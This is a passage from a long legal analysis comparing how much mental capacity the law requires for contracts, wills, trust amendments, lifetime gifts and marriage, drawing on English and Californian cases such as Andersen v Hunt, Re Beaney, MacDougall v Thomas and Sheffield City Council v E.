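Pennsylvania Fiduciary Litigation's *Capacity to Contract* (2008) calls the first test "cognitive" and the second "volitional", and says that many states follow the Restatement. It adds that the volitional test also requires that a reasonable person would not make the transaction. LexPlug's *Farnum v. Silvano* summarises a case where the court adopted both tests and distinguished them from the lower standard for wills, which a person may meet during a lucid interval.

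Only the volitional test requires the other party to have known of the person's condition. A person who could not understand the contract can in principle avoid it even if the other party did not know, which reverses the starting point in *Imperial Loan*. The innocent party has a narrower defence. If the terms were fair, the right to avoid the contract lapses to the extent that performance or changed circumstances would make it unjust to undo the deal.

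A model jury instruction in the UNC School of Government's *Contracts* shows how demanding this defence can be in North Carolina. The party who wants to keep the contract must prove that they:

- did not know of the incapacity and had no reason to know;
- had substantially performed their side;
- took no unfair advantage; and
- cannot get back the value of what they provided.

The neighbour in *Archer* would probably have failed, since he was still suing to make the sale go through.

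Some American critics want to narrow the defence of incapacity. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, describes a proposal by Dean Scott to allow it only for people who, when they signed, had already been found incompetent by a court and placed under full guardianship. The concern is that the present law rests on misconceptions about mental illness and holds back the disability rights movement. The proposal would make contracts with disabled people as secure as contracts with anyone else. It would also have defeated Mr Ortelere's claim, because no court had declared his wife incompetent. Scott acknowledges that some people would lose their protection against harmful contracts.

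### An arbitration agreement in a care home

Cornelio Heyres had a stroke in August 2009 and moved into Oxnard Manor, a nursing facility in California, on 3 October. Four days later he signed an agreement that any claim against the home, including one for malpractice or elder abuse, would go to private arbitration instead of court. He lived there until he died nine years later. When his family sued for neglect and wrongful death, the home asked the court to send the case to arbitration.

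The trial judge refused because Heyres had lacked the capacity to agree, and the California Court of Appeal upheld that decision in *Algo-Heyres v. Oxnard Manor LP* (2023). California's capacity statutes required that he be able to understand and appreciate the rights the agreement affected, its probable consequences, and its significant risks, benefits and reasonable alternatives, which included understanding what it would mean to give up a trial. The court noted that more complicated transactions require greater mental function, and that this was a relatively complex five-page document that used legal terms, referred to several statutes and waived a constitutional right.

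According to his hospital records, he fell far short of that. An occupational therapist had given him the lowest score on a seven-point scale for comprehension, memory and problem solving. Managing a bank account required a six or seven. A month after the stroke, a neurologist put his comprehension at 70–80% of normal, but he could not follow a two-step command. His son Wernher said he did not seem to recognise his wife or his only granddaughter.

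The home relied on its own forms. On the day he signed, a nurse had ticked boxes for "alert", "oriented" and "makes needs known", and doctors had ticked a box for being able to understand and make decisions. The trial judge gave the doctors' forms little weight because the home offered nothing to support them. A tick for general decision-making is also weak evidence that a patient can understand a waiver of trial. The appeal court reviewed whether the evidence supported the trial judge's finding, so it did not reweigh the records.

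The court asked whether Heyres had consented at all and did not consider whether the home knew of his incapacity. The outcome might well have been the same under the English rule. Wernher said that staff discussed his father's condition with him and not with his father, and that he made the decisions about care because his father did not appear to understand the questions. The home would have struggled to show that it had no reason to doubt his father's ability to understand an arbitration agreement.

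## Why California ranks contracts above wills: Andersen v. Hunt (2011) and Marriage of Greenway (2013)

Cornelio Heyres lacked the capacity that California requires for contracts. The state has a separate, easier test for wills, and its Court of Appeal has held that marriage requires less capacity than either. Some English and Canadian judges require more capacity for wills than for contracts, so California's ranking needs a justification. The Court of Appeal found it unclear why contracts should require the most capacity, and the reasons it suggested explain only part of the ranking.

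### The two statutory tests

Sections 810 to 812 of California's Probate Code date from 1995 and cover decisions in general, including contracts, transfers of property and marriage. Section 810 presumes that everyone has capacity. Under section 811, a challenger must prove a deficit in at least one mental function. The functions fall into four groups: alertness and attention, information processing (which includes memory and reasoning), thought processes, and control of mood.

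The deficit must also significantly impair the person's ability to understand and appreciate the consequences of the type of act in question. If Edith hired her roofer in California, proof that she forgot appointments would count only if her poor memory seriously affected her understanding of the roofing contract. As in England, a diagnosis alone does not prove incapacity. O'Grady's *Capacity and the Potential Consequences of Getting it Wrong* (2026), a litigator's guide for lawyers who draft wills and trusts, advises against turning away a client just because they have Alzheimer's disease.

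Section 812 adds the requirements that Heyres failed to meet. The person must be able to understand and appreciate, to the extent each is relevant, the rights and duties involved, the probable consequences for themselves and others, and the significant risks, benefits and reasonable alternatives.

Wills come under section 6100.5 instead. The testator must be able to understand what making a will means, understand and recall their property, and remember and understand their relations to close family and anyone else whose interests the will affects. They also lack capacity if delusions or hallucinations lead them to make gifts they would not otherwise have made. This test is close to the one in *Banks* and has no requirement to understand risks or alternatives.

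Rushing (2016), a retired California judge, traces the gap between the tests for wills and contracts to about a century of case law in *Recent Changes in Testamentary Capacity Rules*. In will disputes, courts asked what testators knew about their families, property and plans, regardless of how complicated the will was. In contract disputes, they started with the document and required more understanding as it became more complex. In 1926 the California Supreme Court said every lawyer knew that a man might still make a valid will after losing the capacity to make a valid deed or do business.

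### Wayne Andersen's trust, bank accounts and life insurance

Wayne Andersen and his wife set up a family trust in 1992 that would leave everything to their children, Stephen and Kathleen, after both parents died. Californians often use a trust in place of a will because it can pass on property without probate, the court process for settling a dead person's estate. Mrs Andersen died in 1993. In 2003 Wayne had a stroke and then began to amend the trust, according to Justice Suzukawa's opinion in *Andersen v. Hunt* (2011).

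The first amendment left 60% of the trust property to Pauline Hunt, Wayne's long-term partner, and split the other 40% equally among Stephen, Kathleen and Stephen's son John. The second provided for Pauline's grandson in case she died before Wayne. The third gave John's share to Stephen. Wayne also moved money into accounts he held jointly with Pauline and changed the beneficiary of his life insurance. After he died in 2006, Stephen and Kathleen challenged all of these changes.

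The trial judge applied sections 810 to 812 throughout, and found that Wayne had lacked capacity for every change and that Pauline had exerted undue influence over the amendments and transfers.

On appeal, Stephen and Kathleen could rely on the wording of section 6100.5, which mentions a "will" but not trusts. Suzukawa agreed that sections 810 to 812 therefore governed the amendments. But those sections refer throughout to the particular act or decision, so the threshold rises with the act's complexity and isn't equally demanding for everything outside a will. If a trust amendment closely resembles a will or codicil in content and complexity, a court should use section 6100.5 to decide whether the person could understand its consequences.

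Wayne's amendments only changed who would receive what share after his death. Stephen and Kathleen pointed out that the original trust was a complicated 16-page document, but they did not argue that the amendments were also complex. The court applied the will test and upheld all three amendments because it found no substantial evidence that Wayne had failed that test or that Pauline's influence had produced the changes.

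The joint accounts and the insurance change still failed, because there was enough evidence that Wayne had lacked capacity for them. It makes sense to require more capacity for a joint account, which can give the other holder access to the money while the owner still needs it, but a new insurance beneficiary receives nothing until the insured person dies. Corey, Ito and Stroh (2012) called the difference in treatment incongruous in *Capacity Standard to Execute Testamentary Instruments*, a proposal from the state bar's trusts and estates section. They pointed out that naming a beneficiary is usually easier to understand than making a will or even a simple trust amendment.

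The law firm Frost Brown Todd (2025) reads *Andersen* as confirming that the nature of the act matters, not the document's label. That reading fits the ruling on the trust amendments well but not the insurance ruling, since the change of beneficiary was as simple as the amendments and, like them, took effect at death.

### When a trust is too complex for the will test

Robert Lintz, a retired property developer worth millions, remarried his former wife Lois in 2005. Over the next three years he signed a series of trust amendments that increased her inheritance and disinherited his two eldest children. In 2008 the couple signed a new trust that Lois's lawyer had prepared on her instructions. It treated all his property as belonging to them both, gave her the benefit of it for life, and allowed her to disinherit his youngest child and leave whatever remained to her own children.

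The trial judge used the will test and found that Robert had capacity. Justice Grover's opinion for the Court of Appeal in *Lintz v. Lintz* (2014) held that the judge should have applied the sliding scale in sections 810 to 812 instead, because the documents were plainly more complex than a will or codicil. They dealt with the spouses' property rights, income for the survivor, and several further trusts, one of them designed around estate tax.

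The mistake did not change the result, because the trial judge had also found undue influence. Robert was afraid of Lois, who had misinformed his lawyers about his wishes, and he had signed the 2008 trust against his new lawyer's advice. California also presumes undue influence when one spouse gains from a property transaction with the other. The spouse who gains must prove that the other acted freely and fully understood the transaction's effects. That rule requires actual understanding, whereas both capacity tests require only the ability to understand.

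After *Andersen* and *Lintz*, Rushing sorts eight common acts as follows:

| Act | Test |
|---|---|
| Making a simple will | Section 6100.5 |
| Making a complex will | Section 6100.5 |
| Making a simple trust | Section 6100.5 |
| Making simple amendments to a complex trust | Section 6100.5 |
| Making a complex trust | Sections 810 to 812 |
| Making complex amendments to a complex trust | Sections 810 to 812 |
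| Opening a joint bank account | Sections 810 to 812 |
| Changing a life-insurance beneficiary | Sections 810 to 812 |

Dr Leonard's English will failed largely because he could not understand the trust it contained. On Rushing's account, a California court would not have considered the will's complexity. If he had made the same gifts through a separate trust, the court would have applied the more demanding test. The form of the document therefore still matters in California, despite the reasoning in *Andersen*.

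The way a lawyer drafts changes to a trust can also affect which test applies. O'Grady thinks a change of beneficiaries, gifts or successor trustee should need only the will test, while restructuring a trust after a remarriage should need more. A lawyer may prefer to replace a trust that has many amendments with a single new document, but signing dozens of new pages makes it easier to argue that the client needed contractual capacity. O'Grady suggests that another short amendment may be safer from challenge. However, the client may find many amendments harder to follow than one document.

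Disputes over capacity now also involve evidence about the document itself. *Old Concept, New Law* (2012), an article for practitioners, advises challengers to emphasise tax planning and any terms that take effect during the person's lifetime. It advises defenders to show that the document was simple to prepare and mainly disposes of property at death. The choice of test can decide the case, as it did for Wayne's amendments.

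### Proposals for one test for all transfers at death

The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that many American states have adopted, avoids most of this argument. Under its section 601, a person needs the same capacity to create, amend or revoke a revocable trust, or add property to it, as to make a will, however complex the trust is. Utah's current version is *Capacity of settlor of revocable trust* (2025). The reasoning is that people use revocable trusts mainly to dispose of property at death, so choosing a trust over a will should not make the test harder.

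Section 601 does not settle whether the will or the contract test applies to other arrangements that take effect at death. Michigan has adopted the section, but Greenleaf Trust (2024), a trust company, notes that courts often disagree about which test to apply to transfers outside probate.

Corey and colleagues proposed a bill that went further than section 601. It would have applied California's will test to wills, revocable trusts and beneficiary designations, but not to irrevocable trusts. The section's executive committee backed it by 19 votes to 11. They expected some lawyers to object that a lower threshold would make it easier to exploit people with failing minds. They replied that the law on undue influence and elder abuse offers better protection, and that disappointed relatives can misuse capacity claims to defeat a person's real wishes.

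Lintz supports the first part of that answer, since undue influence defeated documents that had passed the will test. Andersen is less reassuring, because the claims of incapacity and undue influence over the trust amendments both failed. California has not adopted the proposal. O'Grady's guide still applies the will test to simple wills and simple trust amendments, and requires contractual capacity to create a trust or completely restate one. Unlike Rushing, O'Grady makes no exception for simple trusts.

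### Lyle Greenway's divorce

*Marriage of Greenway* (2013) began in May 2010, when Lyle Greenway, a retired dentist aged 76, applied for a legal separation from Joann, his wife of 48 years. He had moved into a retirement community the year before. He had also given his accountant a power of attorney over his finances and his son Kurt authority over his health care. Joann argued that Lyle was mentally incompetent and that Kurt was behind the application. The couple's estate was worth several million dollars. According to Justice O'Leary's opinion, a retired judge accepted by both sides heard the case, partly at Lyle's assisted-living home. Both sides also agreed that the judge could grant a divorce if Lyle had the capacity to ask for one.

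All four health professionals who gave evidence thought that Lyle had dementia or might have it. His own neurologist and a neuropsychologist considered it mild and thought he could make a reasoned decision about his marriage. The two experts on Joann's side thought that he could not and that others could easily influence him.

Lyle testified for about half an hour. He said that he did not get along with Joann, did not want to live with her and did not believe counselling would help. Asked whether he knew the difference between a guess and an estimate, he replied, "An estimate has got fact; a guess doesn't." The judge gave this answer as much weight as a mistake Lyle had made on a cognitive test. Asked there what a train and a bicycle had in common, Lyle had said that both had wheels, but the expected answer was that both were means of transport. The judge granted the divorce.

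Neither side could find a California case that settled how much capacity a person needs to end a marriage. Lyle's lawyers compared it to making a will. Joann argued for a higher standard, relying partly on *Marriage of Higgason* (1973). In that case, a court declared a woman incompetent about two weeks after her wedding and appointed a conservator (a person who manages someone else's affairs). The California Supreme Court still allowed her divorce because she could exercise a judgment and express a wish that the marriage should end. In *Marriage of Straczynski* (2010), the Court of Appeal added that a person must keep this ability until the proceedings are over.

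The Court of Appeal held that ending a marriage should require about as much capacity as starting one, and that both thresholds are low. It upheld Lyle's divorce and thought there was much more evidence of his capacity than there had been of the wife's in *Higgason*.

Part of that evidence was the powers of attorney, which Lyle had signed six months before he applied for the separation. The court reasoned that signing them required a high level of capacity, so they supported the finding that he could make the less demanding decision to leave his wife. They are useful evidence but not proof, because someone can understand who should manage their money and still be confused about their marriage. This evidence also rested partly on the impression of the lawyer who prepared the documents. She had noticed no mental incapacity, and said she would have sent him to a specialist if she had thought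 he was borderline. The tax adviser who drafted Dr Leonard's will was just as confident that Dr Leonard had capacity, but was wrong.

### The ranking and the presumptions

O'Leary described capacity as a sliding scale, with marriage at the bottom, wills above it and contracts at the top. The contract category also includes transfers of property, gifts, powers of attorney and the creation of trusts. But O'Leary also wrote in the same opinion that the understanding required "depends entirely on the complexity of the decision being made". The two statements are hard to reconcile, because hiring a roofer involves a contract but is much simpler than making a will like Dr Leonard's.

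A person under a conservatorship generally cannot make contracts but may still be able to marry or make a will. Section 810 presumes capacity for decisions in general. For contracts, that presumption reverses under section 39 of the Civil Code only if the person is substantially unable to manage their finances or to resist fraud or undue influence. Whoever wants to uphold the contract must then prove that the person had capacity. O'Leary's summary, that the law presumes capacity to marry or make a will but not to make a contract, is therefore too broad.

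Suppose Edith can no longer manage her money. In California, the roofer would have to prove that she could understand their contract to enforce it, while her son would have to prove that she lacked the capacity to make her will to overturn it. If the medical evidence were evenly balanced, the contract would fail and the will would stand. The ranking therefore affects both how much a person must understand and who wins a doubtful case.

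### Testing the court's reasons

O'Leary wrote that it was "unclear why" wills and marriages have lower thresholds than contracts, then suggested several reasons.

For contracts, the court pointed to the harm they can do to the person signing and to third parties who rely on them. The harm to the signer supports a high threshold, because someone who sells a house too cheaply loses money at once. But the harm to third parties is a reason for a lower threshold, because a high one makes it easier to cancel the contracts they relied on. English law avoids this problem through its rule on what the other party knew.

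For marriage, the court relied on the fundamental right to marry and on the laws that protect spouses and their assets. The right to marry is a good reason to keep the threshold low, whether or not marriage is easy to understand. The protective laws are a weaker reason because they often take effect only after the damage is done. In *Lintz*, Robert's children needed a 15-day trial after his death to undo what he had signed. Divorce has a stronger safeguard because a judge must approve it. The order in Lyle's case also ended the marriage without dividing the couple's property, so he did not need to understand a financial settlement.

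The court also said that a large body of law protects testators and their heirs, but the law protects people who sign contracts too. *Lintz* quotes a Civil Code definition of undue influence that includes taking unfair advantage of another person's "weakness of mind", whereas someone challenging a will must prove coercion, as in England. The difference may be small in practice, because some California courts have required the same proof under both rules, but it does not show that testators are better protected.

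The court's best reason is that a will cannot harm its maker while they are alive. But it can harm other people. Wayne's amendments, which the court treated like a will, cut Stephen and Kathleen's combined share of the trust from 100% to 40%. A testator whose dementia worsens may also lose the capacity to revoke a will they would have regretted. Neither outcome takes anything from the testator during their lifetime, so the court's reason holds, but it doesn't address losses to people like Stephen and Kathleen.

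Corey and colleagues give another reason for a low threshold: it lets more people choose who inherits from them. Cockburn had argued much the same in *Banks*. This reason applies even if a will can do harm, and it explains why the law might accept some risk to the heirs.

Neither reason accounts for California's revocable transfer-on-death deed, which passes a house to a named person when the owner dies. The owner can revoke the deed at any time before then (Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 315 (Roth)*). The bill that created it, the California Legislature's *AB 139* (2015), originally required testamentary capacity. In June 2015 legislators changed this to the capacity to contract, which is the standard in the enacted text (Counsel Stack, *California § 5620*, 2015). An owner may therefore have the capacity to leave a house to a friend by will but not by this deed, even though the deed is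 just as easy to revoke.

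## Giving property away: Re Beaney (1977) and MacDougall v Thomas (2026)

Unlike a will, a lifetime gift can leave the giver worse off immediately. California therefore puts gifts in the same demanding category as contracts. English judges require the giver to be able to understand more when the gift takes a larger share of their property.

### Re Beaney and the size of the gift

Martin Nourse QC, sitting as a deputy High Court judge, set out the English rule in October 1977. ICLR's *In re Beaney, decd* (1978) summarises the case, in which a woman with senile dementia had transferred her house, her only valuable asset, to her daughter.

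Nourse applied the principle in *Gibbons v Wright*, that the understanding required depends on the transaction, to gifts as a scale. If a gift is trivial compared with the giver's other assets, a low degree of understanding is enough. If it is their only valuable asset, they need as much understanding as they would to make a will. They must then understand how much they are giving away and the claims of everyone else who might have received it.

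He reasoned that a gift of this size leaves practically nothing to pass under the giver's will or the intestacy rules. Without the rule, someone too ill to make a will could produce the same result by signing a deed. Edith's house is about 95% of what she owns, so she would need about as much understanding to give it to her daughter as to make a will. She would need far less to give a neighbour £50.

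The woman in *Re Beaney* would have lacked capacity at either end of the scale. The High Court recounted in *Kicks v Leigh* that her dementia was very advanced and getting worse, that she could not have had a lucid interval, and that she was incapable of understanding that she was making an outright gift. Later judges have faced harder cases, in which the dementia was milder or the gift was a large part, but not all, of the giver's property.

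### A gift of nearly half: Blythe v Blythe

In September 2015 Roland Blythe, aged 82, transferred £200,000 to his daughter Corinne so that she could buy her council home at a discount. After his death another daughter, Stephanie, argued that he had lacked capacity. In the High Court's *Corinne Blythe v Stephanie Blythe* (2023), Master McQuail estimated that the gift was about 45% of everything Roland owned. It made his children's shares unequal but still left the others a substantial inheritance. Roland had not touched the money for two years and was unlikely to need it. He therefore needed less understanding to make the gift than to make a will.

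A psychiatrist had diagnosed the donor with moderate dementia in 2013, but on medication his score on a 30-point screening test rose from 16 to 23 within a year. Before the gift he had asked a friend to inspect the property and report on its condition. At the bank, without Corinne in the room, he explained to a member of staff what he wanted to do, and he put another £45,000 into a savings account the same day. These actions were more useful evidence than the test scores because they showed how he had handled the decision in dispute. The judge upheld the gift, although nobody had assessed his capacity at the time and a psychiatrist recorded advanced dementia only two months later.

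Because the threshold depends on the share given away, missing financial records can affect it, and in two cases the judge drew inferences against the person who could have produced them. Stephanie was her father's executor and could have obtained his bank statements, but she produced only one, so the judge assumed that the share given away was no larger than the estimate. In *Kicks*, the recipient withheld the records, so the judge inferred that the money from the sale of Mrs Smith's home was her main asset and applied a high threshold.

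*Kicks* also added to what a giver must be able to understand. Mrs Smith's will left half her estate to her daughter and half to four grandchildren, according to WTLR's *Kicks v Leigh* (2015), so a gift of nearly everything to the daughter largely defeated the will. Nourse had that problem in mind, but the High Court held that Mrs Smith also had to be capable of understanding the gift's effect on her own life, including whether she could still pay for care.

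### How the burden of proof shifts

Someone who challenges a gift loses if the judge cannot decide either way. But once they raise enough doubt about capacity, the burden of producing evidence shifts to the recipient.

The daughter in *Kicks* was badly placed to meet that burden because she had ignored court orders for months and the court had barred her from presenting her own evidence. But the judge held that he could consider all the evidence, whichever side had supplied it. The grandchildren's own witnesses thought that Mrs Smith had been able to decide where to live. The judge found too little doubt to shift the burden, and said that the challenge would have failed even if the burden had shifted.

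The shift often makes no difference to the result. In *Gorjat v Gorjat* (2010), which the High Court discussed in *Kicks*, the judge thought it borderline whether the challengers had raised enough doubt, but found that the evidence as a whole proved capacity. The rule matters most when there is real doubt and little evidence to resolve it.

### Jeanne MacDougall's will and codicil

The High Court's *Gary Alexander MacDougall v Lloyd Philip Thomas & Ors* (2026) concerned a will, a codicil and a large gift that Jeanne MacDougall signed between 2011 and 2015, as her Alzheimer's disease progressed. Nicola Rushton KC, a deputy judge, had to decide whether Jeanne MacDougall had capacity for each.

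Jeanne was the widow of Alec, a London property developer who had tried to treat their two children equally. Their son Gary had taken over the family business. After Alec died in 2002, Jeanne gradually moved in with their daughter Sandra and Sandra's husband Philip, and paid at least £500,000 for a basement flat in their house. Her 2008 will left two rental properties to Gary's side of the family and two to Sandra and Philip. In March 2011, aged 82, she signed a new will that left all four to Sandra and Philip. They were already due to receive almost everything else, so Gary would get practically nothing.

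The new will looked rational, so Gary had to raise a real doubt about his mother's capacity, and he did. A nurse diagnosed dementia in October 2012, and family messages from a year earlier suggested that relatives were looking after Jeanne. Philip had also sent himself an email the day before she met the tax adviser who drew up the will. The email was a request for the two changes, written in the first person as if Jeanne were speaking. The judge thought it was probably a script to remind her what to say.

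Sandra and Philip then had to show that she had capacity. They succeeded mainly because the psychiatrists on both sides agreed that she did. Working backwards from her later test scores, the psychiatrists thought she had only mild problems in March 2011, probably limited to memory. She was also still driving and working in the business's office.

Gary's barrister argued that Jeanne had to be able to weigh up everything each side of the family had received, including the business, to work out what equal treatment would mean. The judge held that the *Banks* test does not require this. Jeanne was making two changes to her existing will, and she understood that they would cut Gary out. Sandra and Philip had spent years persuading her that Gary had already had enough, but they had not coerced her, so the will was valid.

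In March 2013 Gary heard that his mother was leaving everything to Sandra, and threatened to take Sandra to court once Jeanne was dead. A month later Jeanne signed the codicil that made Philip an executor in Gary's place. Her impairment was by then mild to moderate, worse than when she made the will. The codicil contained a standard clause confirming the rest of the will, so Gary's barrister argued that the codicil required as much capacity as the will itself. The judge called this approach artificial and upheld the codicil, because Jeanne needed to understand only the simple change it made.

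This ruling is hard to reconcile with Nourse's remark in *Re Beaney* that a will always requires a high degree of understanding. A codicil is also a testamentary document, and this one required very little understanding. The principle Nourse took from *Gibbons v Wright* explains the result better than his remark does.

### The gift of 21 Avenue Crescent

On 29 April 2015 Jeanne, now 86, signed a transfer giving 21 Avenue Crescent, a rental property worth £1.25 million, to Sandra and Philip. They held a power of attorney for her by then, but it did not allow them to make such a large gift to themselves without the Court of Protection's approval. They were already due to inherit the property under her will.

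The judge placed this gift below the top of Nourse's scale because Jeanne owned other valuable properties and was not giving away most of her estate. But the property was worth a great deal, she might need its rent or capital to pay for care, and it was one of the main gifts in her will. The judge therefore required "a fairly high degree of understanding", though less than for a will. Jeanne had to be able to:

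- understand her wider financial circumstances;
- understand what she might need in future, including for care;
- understand how the property's income and capital value fitted into those needs; and
- assess the claims of other people who might have received it, particularly Gary.

Jeanne did not have to weigh those claims as fully as a testator would. But most of the list concerns her own finances, which the *Banks* test does not cover because a testator will be dead when the will takes effect. It is therefore slightly misleading to call the threshold lower than the one for a will.

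Dr Series, the psychiatrist who gave evidence for Sandra and Philip, accepted that Jeanne had capacity if she did not have to consider the other gifts she had made. Dr Series doubted that she had capacity if the relevant information also included her own circumstances and future needs, her earlier gifts, how her children had behaved towards her and the claims of other possible heirs. The medical evidence was the same in both cases, and while a psychiatrist can say what a patient is able to understand, a judge has to decide what the law requires them to understand.

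Dr Series linked the narrow list to the Mental Capacity Act 2005 and the wide one to *Re Beaney*. The two tests may differ less than that suggests. The Act counts the reasonably foreseeable consequences of a decision as relevant information, and for a woman of 86 with dementia, an obvious consequence of giving property away is having less money to pay for care.

### How the assessment missed her confusion

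Jeanne's solicitor, Mr Tracey, met her in November 2014 and thought she knew what she wanted to do. She had told him she attended an Alzheimer's clinic, so he wrote to her GP. The GP replied that Jeanne could decide what to eat or how to spend an afternoon, but not necessarily "weighty financial matters", and recommended an independent assessment.

The solicitor then instructed Dr Mukherjee but did not explain the legal test or describe Jeanne's finances. When the doctor asked whether she had other children and whether there was a will, the solicitor told him about Gary but did not mention the will.

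Dr Mukherjee saw Jeanne alone in February 2015. At one point she forgot who he was and thought he had come about office work, but she understood once he reminded her. She told him she wanted to give Sandra and Philip the house where she used to live, 22 Avenue Gardens, and did not need it because she now lived with them. She had lived there early in her marriage, but it was a different property from 21 Avenue Crescent, which had only ever been let to tenants.

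After the assessment, Philip or Sandra told the doctor that the correct number was 21. They knew the two numbers belonged to separate properties, but the doctor came away thinking that Jeanne had merely mixed up a house number. He concluded that she had capacity, partly because she understood that she would lose all control over the property once she gave it away.

When the solicitor read the report, he told the doctor that there were two properties and asked for changes. The doctor deleted the words about the house where Jeanne used to live and kept his conclusion. Neither of them asked her which property she meant. The edit removed the clearest sign in the report that she was confused. The judge relied on the original version, and the doctor agreed in court that, with hindsight, it would have been a good idea to see her again.

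Sandra and Philip's barrister accepted that Jeanne had probably been thinking of the wrong property but called this a lapse of memory. The two buildings had similar names, stood on neighbouring roads and contained five flats each, so he argued that the considerations were the same for both. The argument has some force, because the judge had said of the 2011 will that forgetting about property does not amount to incapacity. But in 2015 the mistake also affected Jeanne's reason for making the gift. She no longer needed her old home to live in, but that had no bearing on whether she could do without the rent from a block of flats.

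The judge found that Jeanne had lacked capacity. One difficulty with this finding is that the test depends on what a person could have understood after a full explanation. Nobody told her that she had named the wrong property, so nobody learned whether she could have followed the correction. According to the solicitor's note, she had told him three months earlier that she did not need the rent. The judge gave the solicitor's opinion of her capacity no weight, partly because he was in reality acting for both sides. The rule in *Parker v Felgate* did not help either, because for the same reason there was no reliable evidence that she had capacity when she first gave instructions.

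The judge's other main reason was that Jeanne could not make any real assessment of her own present or future financial needs. This reason does not depend on the confusion over the properties. The judge added that Jeanne seemed unable to assess what her children had already received, beyond saying that Gary had been given the business and its property. This is close to the assessment that the judge had said Jeanne did not need to make for her will, but it carried less weight here than her inability to assess her own needs.

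The gift was therefore voidable, and the judge would also have set it aside for undue influence. Both barristers agreed that incapacity makes a gift voidable rather than void, and the High Court accepted this as the better view. In *Blythe*, three years earlier, the High Court had called the point unsettled.

The ruling may change little for Gary. If those administering Jeanne's estate set the gift aside, the property will return to the estate and pass to Sandra and Philip under the 2011 will, although they will have to pay any inheritance tax due on it. Jeanne, who most needed protection from the gift, had died six years before the ruling.

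### When there are several gifts

Jeanne had already given Sandra's side of the family a great deal. In September 2008 she transferred the family's holiday home to a trust for Sandra, Philip and their children. A month later she gave Sandra and Philip a rental property in Argyle Road worth about £750,000. Gary challenged both gifts on grounds of undue influence, not incapacity.

Sandra and Philip's barrister pointed out that Argyle Road was only one of Jeanne's five substantial rental properties. Jeanne had told Gary that she gave it away to protect friends who were tenants there. The judge thought this a weak reason for such a valuable gift and considered the two transfers together. Jeanne had planned and made them together, and the second added to the value she was giving away. The transfers also broke with the family's practice of matching a gift to one child with a gift to the other.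 This context helped raise the presumption of undue influence, which Sandra and Philip failed to rebut.

Courts have a similar reason to consider a series of gifts as a whole when judging capacity. Suppose someone owns five houses of equal value and nothing else, and gives them away one at a time. The first gift takes 20% of their property, and the next three take 25%, 33% and 50% of what is left. If a court judged each gift separately, only the fifth would dispose of the giver's only valuable asset and so clearly require as much understanding as a will. By then the giver would already have given away four of the five houses.

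To set the threshold for the 2015 gift, the judge in *MacDougall* compared 21 Avenue Crescent with what Jeanne still owned, without adding the earlier gifts together. Those gifts mattered only as something she should have been able to take into account. This approach protects a giver who has lost track of earlier gifts, but it can set a lower threshold than counting the whole series would.

### The giver's future security

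Under section 8.1 of the American *Restatement (Third) of Property*, a person making an irrevocable gift needs the capacity to make a will. The section also explicitly requires them to be able to understand how the gift may affect their own future financial security and that of anyone who depends on them.

The Restatement requires at least the capacity to make a will for any irrevocable gift, whereas *Re Beaney* never requires more than that. Under the Restatement, Roland Blythe would have needed that capacity to give Corinne the £200,000, and he would also have needed to understand how the gift might affect his own finances. He might well have met this standard, since he put other savings aside on the same day. But section 8.1 has no lower standard for small gifts. Read literally, it would require Edith to have the capacity to make a will before she could give her neighbour £50, which seems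 excessive.

For large gifts, the Restatement is clearer than the English rule. Judges still quote Nourse's formula, which mentions the claims of other people and the extent of the property but not the giver's future needs. A solicitor or doctor who relied on it alone could fail to ask about those needs, which was the most important question in Jeanne's case. According to Gary's barrister, she had £98,968.06 in her account on the day she signed, and the gift created a capital gains tax bill of about £187,763. Within a year she had moved permanently into a care home that cost about £5,000 a month.

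## Getting married: Sheffield City Council v E (2004) and Re DMM (2017)

Marriage can redirect more of a person's property than a large lifetime gift, yet English judges require much less understanding from someone who marries. Jeanne MacDougall had to be able to understand her finances, her future needs and her son's claims to give away one rental property, whereas marrying would have required only a rough understanding of what marriage is. *Sheffield City Council v E* (2004) is the main authority for this low threshold. *Re DMM* (2017) added that the person must be able to understand that marriage cancels an earlier will, but later judgments have left that requirement in doubt.

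### What E had to understand

Sheffield City Council asked the High Court to stop a woman, E, from marrying a man, S. E functioned at the level of a 13-year-old, and S had a serious record of sexual violence, according to the case digest *Sheffield City Council v E; Re E (An Alleged Patient)*. Before an expert assessed E, the two sides asked Mr Justice Munby which questions the expert should answer.

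Munby held that the expert should ask whether E could marry, not whether she could marry S. He also held that he had no power to consider whether the marriage would be good for her. Mostyn (2021), in *NB v MI*, quotes Munby's two-part test: the person must understand the nature of the marriage contract, and the duties and responsibilities that normally attach to marriage. Knowing that a wedding is taking place is not enough. The person must understand that the couple are agreeing to live together and love each other to the exclusion of others, usually in a shared home, and that each can expect the other's company and support.

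Munby reasoned that every marriage is the same contract. Hayden (2026), in *A Local Authority v AC and others (Consent to Marriage)*, quotes Munby's example of a choice between a loving pauper and a violent millionaire. The choice may change a person's life, but the contract and its legal consequences are the same either way. Munby also relied on *Durham v Durham* (1885), in which Sir James Hannen, the judge in *Parker v Felgate*, called marriage a very simple contract that does not take much intelligence to understand.

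Marriage looks simple partly because this test leaves out the complicated parts, such as what happens to the couple's property. The harm a high threshold would do is a better reason than simplicity for keeping it low. The judge in *Re DMM* warned that a high threshold would unfairly deny people with impaired capacity the married life open to everyone else. Hayden adds that for many women, in some cultures and religions, marriage is the only route to children and family life. People lose a great deal when the state decides that they cannot marry. Lorr (2026) describes how an American state tried to annul the marriage of Tom and Lucinda Barnes, who both had intellectual disabilities, several years after their wedding.

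*In the Estate of Park* (1954) had already compared marriage with wills. Robert Park remarried and signed a new will on the same day. The will failed because he lacked testamentary capacity, but the Court of Appeal upheld the marriage because he could understand what marrying meant. One judge said that a man of limited abilities might understand marriage but be unable to make a complicated will if he suddenly came into money. In *Greenway*, California's Court of Appeal also ranked marriage below wills in the capacity required. The comparison is weaker for simple documents, since Jeanne MacDougall's codicil required very little understanding.

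### Why judges do not assess the intended spouse

A council challenged Munby's approach in *Stockport v EKK* (2025). EKK, a woman in her eighties with vascular dementia, wanted to marry a man about 20 years younger. Local Government Lawyer's *Court of Protection considers correct legal test* reports that the council suspected him of mismanaging her money, although no court had made findings against him. An expert concluded that she could not make decisions about her care, home, finances or contact with other people, but could decide to marry.

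The council argued that EKK's real decision was whether to marry this particular man, so the court should assess her capacity to decide that. Mr Justice Trowell acknowledged that the argument had force but rejected it. Accepting it would have required him to choose which facts about the man EKK must be able to weigh, and no judge does that for people whose capacity is not in question. *Marriage, capacity & the limits of protection* (Mellor, 2026) calls this danger "spouse vetting".

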